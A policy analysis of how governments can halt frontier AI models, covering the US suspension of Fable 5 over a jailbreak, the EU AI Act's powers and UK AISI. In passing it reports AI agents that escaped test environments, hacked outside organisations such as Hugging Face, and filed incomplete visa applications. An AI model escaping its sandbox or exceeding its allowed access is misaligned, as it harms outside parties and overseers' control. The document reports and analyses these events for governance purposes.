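Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Officials also worried that China could copy the model through distillation, or training another model on its answers (Semafor, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). They had some reason to doubt that access restrictions would hold. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to access an earlier restricted version of Mythos, Tom's Hardware reports.

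David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. People close to Anthropic replied that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything.

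If officials were right about the jailbreak, they had a strong case for acting within hours. Attackers could have copied the method, and nobody could have undone the resulting break-ins, whereas a shutdown can be reversed. Anthropic would have lost sales by withdrawing the model, so it was poorly placed to make the decision alone. These reasons justify a short halt even on thin evidence, but they support an 18-day halt much less strongly, because engineers could test the jailbreak claim in that time.

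Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that, in the company's tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable had found. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls.

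Officials and Anthropic disagreed about which abilities the jailbreak had unlocked. Officials believed it gave access to the dangerous abilities of Mythos. If so, it hardly matters that weaker models could find the same few bugs. Anthropic said it unlocked only routine defensive work, which would mean the shutdown denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, but its test was specific enough for others to repeat.

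### An export that never leaves the server

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without making a public rule. According to Just Security, Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

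The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from specified countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, including allies. The letter also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable's users only send questions and receive answers, and the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that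 potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could answer that users can extract much of the technology from Fable's answers through distillation.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He thought the legal basis was at least plausible, since some of a model's answers, such as those about building hacking tools, could themselves be controlled information. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law covered it.

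Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. Under the export regulations, a company can appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS, who belongs to the same department that issued the order. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the ordinary law under which courts review federal agencies, so a company that sues is left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that officials exceeded their powers. Anthropic complied and negotiated. A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

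The standard was no clearer. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether his department had tested other models the same way, and who would decide when access could resume (Rep. Liccardo's office (2026)). One of them, Jay Obernolte, is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. If a leading legislator on AI had to ask these questions, other developers could hardly have known how to avoid the same treatment.

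### Terms for lifting the controls

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often.

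Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research. Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

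Most of these promises serve safety, and some continued work Anthropic was already doing, but several had little to do with the fault that prompted the shutdown. An official who can halt a model indefinitely without ever saying what would end the halt can bargain for almost anything. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) observed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown could hinder the sale.

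### GPT-5.6 and licensing without a licence

On 25 June news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and released the model the next day to about 20 companies.

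| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Compulsory licence under export law | Request |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access | At first nobody; from 26 June, over 100 US organisations (Mythos only) | About 20 companies |
| Duration | About 18 days | About two weeks |
| Formal order to challenge | Yes | No |

The people involved described the arrangement differently. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the 20 companies, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman referred to an approval process involving Lutnick, but a White House official said that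 "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

The official was right about the law, but in practice the request was hard for OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market within a day after the competitor declined to withdraw it. An official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

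In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, the policy writer whose ideas Fathom developed into its model legislation, called the result a de facto licensing regime. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. Developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so delays are expensive. If a model had six months at the frontier, a suspension as long as Fable's would use up a tenth of that time.

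Ball has a tie to OpenAI, and he opens his essay by stating that it does not represent the company's views, officially or unofficially. OpenAI stood to gain if the government accepted his argument, because GPT-5.6 was restricted when he wrote. But he had made the same argument when Trump signed the order, before any of these restrictions. He had also worked in Trump's White House and accepted that the government's worries about catastrophic risk were legitimate.

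He wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard. They let both companies go ahead within about two weeks, before the order's classified benchmark was due. His central point still holds, because a developer that gets permission without knowing why is no better able to predict the next decision.

### CAISI and the intelligence agencies

The federal government already had a body that could have tested Amazon's claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, tests models before release for cyber, biological and chemical dangers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers take part voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with it before 2026, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed expanded ones in May.

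But CAISI was in poor shape. According to Ball, officials dismissed a new director within days of hiring him, although he was one of the few people in government with experience at frontier developers. Ball also cites reports that the rest of the staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared and could not communicate with other agencies. The June executive order doesn't mention CAISI, though it requires consultation with the Secretary of Commerce through the standards institute.

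CAISI's researchers eventually tested Fable. Anthropic reports that they examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government's own specialists apparently admired safeguards that its officials had judged too weak to leave in public use. The officials may still have been right, since a strong system can have one dangerous flaw, but the specialists' assessment suggests that they would have made a better decision on 12 June if they had had CAISI's findings.

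CAISI also describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, and Hatheway doubts that such a body is independent of the companies. CAISI's dependence on the administration seems more pressing, because testers may be reluctant to contradict officials who can remove a director within days.

The intelligence agencies have staff with security clearances and know how foreign states attack computers, so they can judge some dangers that a civilian tester cannot. One objection to giving them the decision is that the NSA has an interest in using security holes for espionage, which is also a problem for Representative Gottheimer's bill. Another is that the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which was in open conflict with Anthropic. The NSA's director, who decides which models the executive order covers, answers to the defense secretary.

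### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Defense Department is a customer of the companies it would help judge. Early in 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's models without some of the limits the company insisted on in its contracts. Anthropic refused to let the military use the models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove the company's products from military work, though the NSA and other parts of the government kept working with it, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). In early June Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the designation. The day before Lutnick sent his letter, Fortune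 (2026) reported that the litigation between the two sides was still unresolved.

Any customer may refuse a supplier's conditions and buy elsewhere, but designating the supplier a security risk can also deter its other customers. The NSA's continued use of Anthropic's models makes it harder to believe that they were dangerous. Rozenshtein called the designation "legally dubious", and Reuters described it as retaliation.

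This history makes it reasonable to ask whether the Fable order was also retaliation. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Officials planned no similar controls on other models, even though Anthropic said that several could do what Amazon's report described. OpenAI kept 20 customers after receiving a request, whereas the order left Anthropic with no customers for Fable.

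There is good evidence against a connection between the order and the earlier disputes. The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, and officials first asked the company to act voluntarily. Two weeks later they restricted OpenAI, which was not in a dispute with the Pentagon over such limits, so their concern evidently extended beyond one company. Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and it lifted the controls in less than three weeks. Sacks denied any connection. OpenAI may also have been treated more mildly because it agreed to the government's request.

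The public evidence points more to a hurried reaction by officials who already distrusted Anthropic than to a planned punishment. But distrust can affect judgement unintentionally, and Commerce published no criteria that outsiders could use to check whether it did. Whatever the officials intended, the government lacked independence in appearance by GAO's standard.

The US government also wants to beat China, and the executive order commits it to American "global AI dominance" as well as to security. Fear of China was a reason to restrict Fable, because Chinese users might obtain it, and also a reason to restore it, because a long shutdown could weaken a leading American company. An official can cite China to support either decision, so the goal of beating it does little to restrain favouritism.

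### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to submit its recommendations.

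Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), an AFP report. He therefore doesn't come from a developer, but he will depend on others for technical advice. Trump still takes advice on AI from Sacks, a venture capitalist, and from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has a stake in the developers' success. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

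Clayton takes a firmer line on responsibility than the voluntary accord does. On 17 October he said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a developer is responsible if its product breaks into someone else's website (MeriTalk, 2026). He wants a process for reporting incidents quickly, and the task force is considering making reports mandatory. He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again.

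Compulsory reports would give officials evidence they now get only when a company chooses to disclose it or a competitor or investor calls them. But Clayton has also said that "the risk of not being first is high", and that the government should stay informed without holding developers back. His job is both to keep the United States ahead in AI and to police the companies that keep it ahead, so a separate agency would find it easier to deliver an unwelcome report.

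The FTC has no authority to license models, but it could do some of this policing under existing law, because it can demand documents and sue companies that deceive consumers. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The investigation might expose a company that had misdescribed its safety work. Ferguson, who heads it, also sits on the task force, which could help the two bodies share information. But the task force reports to the president's chief of staff and has been told to keep the same companies in the lead.

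### Safeguards for a power to halt

Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amodei had made the same proposal days earlier. So the dispute was mostly about how the government should use such a power.

Published criteria would have made the largest difference. After the shutdown, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could find the method. Officials could publish a scale like this without revealing any particular jailbreak. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's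 tests were sound. But developers shouldn't decide what score justifies a halt, because they would then be setting the limits of the government's power over them.

Officials should also have to give the developer written reasons. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to guess which fault to fix. Some evidence will be secret, but officials can show it to the developer's employees who have security clearances. The reasons should include a comparison with models already on the market. If those models can do the same thing, officials should either restrict them too or explain why the new one is different.

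A time limit would let officials act fast on weak evidence without keeping a model offline for weeks on that evidence alone. They could first suspend the model for perhaps seven days while CAISI tried to reproduce the fault, and continue the suspension only if the tests supported an extension. The FRONTIER Act allows a provisional order to last 45 days, longer than the whole Fable suspension, and courts could hear only constitutional objections during that time.

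A judge should therefore be able to review a halt within days. Judges often defer to the executive on national security, but clear criteria and a written comparison would give them something definite to check. American judges already examine secret evidence in closed sessions when the government seeks permission for intelligence surveillance. Congress would also have to close the route that Lutnick used, because the FRONTIER Act's bar on other orders covers only imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick instead cited foreign military intelligence in his letter, and a future Secretary could do the same.

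None of these protections would have helped OpenAI, because it never received an order. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release, publish it within a few days, and either withdraw it or turn it into a formal order within a week. When requests are private, officials can treat companies they favour more gently than companies they dislike, and courts and competitors have no record to compare. Some developers would still prefer a quiet arrangement, and publicity could alarm their investors.

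## Public regulators in Europe: the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute

The US government had to use an export law to suspend Claude Fable 5, but the European Union has a law written for AI. The EU AI Act, which legislators agreed in 2024, sets out how officials may inspect a general-purpose model and take it off the market. Its duties for developers of these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. Britain has no such law, and its AI Security Institute (AISI) can't order a developer to do anything, though it has more technical skill than most government bodies in this field.

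### From a question to a fine

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

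A case normally starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the developer must answer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the whole system. At this stage, the Commission has only the developer's own account to rely on.

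If the developer's account is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, even when the developer's paperwork is in order. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". Source code alone reveals little about how a model will behave, because behaviour depends mostly on the weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills this gap by allowing officials to ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. METR's access at Anthropic is narrower because it excludes the model's architecture.

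The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from collecting the test questions and training its next model on them. But the evaluators should keep their own logs, because investigators would need a record if a test went wrong, as Irregular's did.

As a third step, the Commission can ask a developer under Article 93 to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article requires only that a withdrawal be necessary and appropriate, although withdrawal is far more drastic. A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of requesting further measures.

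These requests are closer to orders, because the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and the risk of an increase gives a developer with a weak case some reason not to appeal.

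For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying a halt, $10 million a day, would pass $900 million after three months and keep rising. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties when it lists what to consider in setting an amount, but it expressly grants only the power to fine. A developer that expected to earn several billion euros by keeping a model on sale might decide to pay the fine. The Commission could perhaps fine it again for continuing to refuse, though nobody has tested this.

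All of this takes time, but the July regulation adds a faster power. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. This could be the Commission's most useful power, but it is also the most open to challenge. Articles 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission has used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power to halt models. The provision on interim measures also sets no time limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would have one.

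### Training before release

None of these powers clearly lets the Commission stop a training run before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. The strongest measures in Article 93, withdrawal and recall, apply only to models that a company has already offered to others.

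The European Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. It may therefore get early warning of a training run that it has no clear power to stop.

The attack on Hugging Face started a public dispute over this gap. OpenAI's agents broke in during a test, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, disagrees. He says in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, that the Commission can enforce the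 law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official took a narrower position in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

The Commission's argument is stronger for models OpenAI had already released than for those it had not. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models METR and Redwood investigated, was released to the public two days before the attack began. The research exclusion covers models "before they are placed on the market", so it is hard to see how it would apply to a model already on sale. The attack also took place about three weeks before the Commission could fine anyone. OpenAI's duties already applied in July, but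 its lawyers might still contest a penalty for that month.

Even if the courts accept the Commission's reading, the rules would apply only after a model has escaped and done damage in Europe, so officials could punish the escape but not prevent it. Legislators could fix this by making the safety duties apply as soon as a developer has to notify the Commission, and by letting the Commission suspend training and internal use as well as sales.

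### A regulator that also promotes AI

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Its staff are Commission employees, the EU budget funds it, and the commissioners, who are politicians, have the final say on its most important decisions. Developers cannot withdraw its funding or dismiss its inspectors, which is a large advantage over private overseers.

The Commission also wants European AI companies to succeed. In June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German company Siemens, as special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe has warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up and has asked for substantial public money, according to UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI*. He doesn't run the AI Office, but the office is itself responsible for both enforcement and innovation. It gave updates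 on both at a meeting of an advisory body in November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

This conflict could make the Commission either lenient or harsh. It has reason to be gentle with Mistral, the French developer, and hard on Mistral's American competitors. But Europe depends on American technology, and earlier EU fines on American companies have angered Washington. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms. The fear of angering Washington seems the stronger influence at present, because most frontier developers are American. Moving enforcement to a separate agency would deal with the wish to promote European companies, but it would do less about the fear of Washington, because the governments behind the agency would share that fear.

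Staffing also limits the AI Office, which employs around 125 people. Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned between 15 and 20 supervisors to each of the eight largest bank groups. At that rate, 125 people could cover six to eight developers if they did nothing else, but the office has already sent questions to more than 30 companies.

The office can draw on outside help. Since the summer it has opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints, and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies may notice faults early, but may hesitate to report a supplier they depend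 on.

### The scientific panel and outside experts

A scientific panel of 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, advises the office. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission doesn't have to act in either case. An alert would still be awkward to ignore, especially if the public knew about it, so the Commission should have to publish its reasons whenever it declines to act on one.

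The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, either from the panel or after an open call. The July regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and to examine the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must also declare their interests. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether the objection is sound.

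These rules are better than most US arrangements because the developer neither picks the expert nor judges the expert's independence. But they are still loose, because the Commission must consider an expert's ties to developers but no particular tie automatically disqualifies anyone. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic ought to rule it out of any evaluation of Claude. METR is a harder case because its agreements with developers are unpaid. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent contract of any kind, it would lose many of the people who know how to do evaluations.

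The safety chapter of the Code of Practice also commits developers that sign it to finding qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

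The developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, so the Code has the same weakness as Gujarat's audits. The second exception could also reward a developer for a half-hearted search. The AI Office could reduce both problems by publishing its own list of qualified evaluators, since a developer could then hardly claim that none existed.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, including external evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks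 with the office.

In October the Commission turned to the summer's attacks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, met the scientific panel on 9 October. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The panel helped write the Commission's questions to the companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, explain whether it had affected the EU, and say what they had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

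Calling this an "investigation" slightly overstates it. A request for information comes before formal proceedings, and the Commission can send one without suspecting anybody of a breach. By early December, it had announced no formal steps beyond asking questions. In a November open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

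Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and asking questions first is sensible when the law is in dispute. The Commission has always said that it prefers to start with informal dialogue. It is harder to defend how little it has told the public. It did not name the companies that received the August requests, and Regnier declined to give AFP details of what developers had provided. The Commission could publish a summary of the incidents without revealing trade secrets, and this would be useful to European companies that run the kinds of systems the agents attacked.

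### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which puts AISI's at roughly $80 million. AISI has used that money to hire technical staff who could work at a frontier developer, and some of them have. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming its chief scientist.

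Developers voluntarily give AISI access to their models, often before release. In return, they get a free expert test that they can tell customers and ministers about, and AISI sees models that most outsiders can't. But AISI has no legal right to that access, and it can't delay a release or fine a company.

In an April 2026 evaluation, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners, on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which no model AISI had previously tested had done. When it published the results, AISI cautioned that nobody was defending the simulated network, so they did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

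This was a clear public finding about a dangerous ability, from a body with no stake in Anthropic's sales. Its practical effect is less clear, because the evaluation supported Anthropic's own earlier decision to restrict the model. Two months later the US government, not a European one, made Anthropic withdraw a model.

The EU's experience with Mythos was worse. Officials had to wait months to test it after the American export controls, and one told AFP that this could happen again. AISI faces the same risk, because the letter that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allied governments. A European law can require a developer to give inspectors access to its model, but the developer can't easily comply if its own government forbids it.

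### Whether to give AISI legal powers

The Labour government promised in 2024 to introduce a law regulating the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the law would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By September 2026 the government had not introduced a bill.

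The first argument for a statute is that ministers can easily change AISI now. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day they announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its AI in public services. Both choices may have been reasonable, but Parliament had no vote on what AISI should examine, and the department that runs AISI was also seeking business with a company AISI tests. Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* adds that clear British rules could influence companies and governments abroad, and would make compliance more predictable for developers.

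Opponents worry that legal powers would damage AISI's working relationship with developers. Companies that now voluntarily show AISI their unreleased models might give a regulator only what the law required, and deal with it through lawyers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* identifies two difficulties with enforcement: geopolitics and how much less governments know than developers. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so developers could more credibly threaten to leave it.

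Both sides are partly right, and Parliament could guarantee AISI's existence, budget and right to test models without making it a regulator. Another body would receive its findings and decide whether to halt a model. Developers would have less reason to treat every conversation with a tester as the start of a legal case. AISI would also no longer depend on developers' goodwill for access to their next model, as METR still does.

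### Peter Wills's case for supervision

The AI Office's informal talks with developers resemble the way governments oversee banks. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that frontier AI needs this kind of regulation, known as supervision. He defines it as regulation in which public officials can obtain a great deal of information from a company at any time and have discretion over what to do about it.

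He thinks fixed rules fall short because the technology changes too fast. Legislators who write a detailed rule today must guess which dangers will matter in two years, and many of the most serious ones are still speculative. The rule could be so strict that it blocks useful work for no benefit, or so loose that it might miss the real problem. Companies can also learn to satisfy a predictable rule without becoming any safer. A supervisor can instead begin by watching companies, and tighten its demands if evidence of danger grows.

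Wills wants supervisors to go beyond reports by reading internal documents, sitting in on meetings, interviewing employees at every level and asking for more data whenever something puzzles them. They could then learn of new capabilities before the public does and see how a developer uses its own models internally. They would have discretion to advise a developer privately, require changes, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. The law would forbid companies to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. This would close the gap in the AI Act, because the supervisor's authority would begin with the training run.

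Wills doesn't recommend supervision for every industry. In a longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow it only when it meets three conditions:

- No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
- The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion.
- Supervision could actually achieve it.

The first condition is the most debatable. Fixed rules work well enough for requirements such as a deadline for reporting incidents or a ban on deleting a model that inspectors have tested, but they work badly when someone has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. The FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs expected benefits against catastrophic risk, shows how poor a written standard for that judgment can be. So supervision looks necessary for such judgments, with ordinary rules covering the rest.

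On the second condition, the suspension of Fable 5 shows the risk of discretion, because officials imposed it without published criteria. Wills could fairly reply that those officials lacked the knowledge that is supposed to go with discretion. A supervisor that had been following Anthropic's safeguards for months would have had to guess much less on 12 June. But knowing more wouldn't have made the officials explain their decision, so the duty to give written reasons should apply to supervisors too.

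Whether AI supervision meets the third condition depends mainly on the supervisors. Wills accepts that they may become too deferential to the companies they oversee, particularly when those companies can pay them much more. Discretion makes this worse than fixed rules would, because a supervisor can be lenient without breaking a rule and the public rarely sees the confidential exchanges. Regulators can counter this by moving supervisors between companies every few years, making them wait before taking a job with one, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. The last seems especially suitable for AI, because a lenient judgement stands out when colleagues have applied the same test to a competitor.

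Supervisors can also be too strict and delay a useful model over a danger that turns out to be imaginary. The delay hurts the company immediately, while an official who approves a harmful model may lose their career, so an honest official could easily become too cautious.

The third danger is leaks, because a supervisor that held confidential files from every frontier developer would be a very attractive target for foreign intelligence services. Officials can lower this risk by examining weights at the developer's premises instead of taking copies. Wills considers none of these problems serious enough to undermine supervision, but that judgment depends on how well supervision has worked elsewhere.

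### Two tests of bank supervision

Banks have been supervised for longer than almost any other industry. *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* (Conti-Brown and Vanatta) describes bank supervision as public and private participation in managing financial risk. Governments can't leave this to the banks, because governments have to deal with whatever risk the banks fail to control. Tarullo (2026) points out that Congress told American supervisors to keep banks safe and sound but never specified how safe. Complete safety would mean very little lending, so supervisors have had to decide for themselves which practices to curtail. Daniel Tarullo used to lead this work at the Federal Reserve, so he has both experience of it and a reason to defend it. AI supervisors would have the same problem, since the only way to eliminate all risk from frontier models is not to build them.

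The stress tests of 2009 are the best-known success. During the financial crisis, investors did not know which American banks were close to failure. Supervisors estimated what each of the 19 largest bank groups would lose in the same hypothetical recession. They found that ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in total, and published the result for each bank by name. Nearly all of the ten raised the money from private sources within months, and confidence in the banks began to recover.

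Supervisors could do this because they had the legal right to see the banks' confidential records and the staff to analyse them. Using the same scenario for every bank made the results comparable, and publishing them made it hard to soften the results for a favoured bank. The government had also promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it, so the tests weren't solely responsible for the outcome. For AI, a supervisor could run the same set of dangerous-capability tests on every frontier model and publish the results side by side, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

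Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed in a different way. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023, frightened customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

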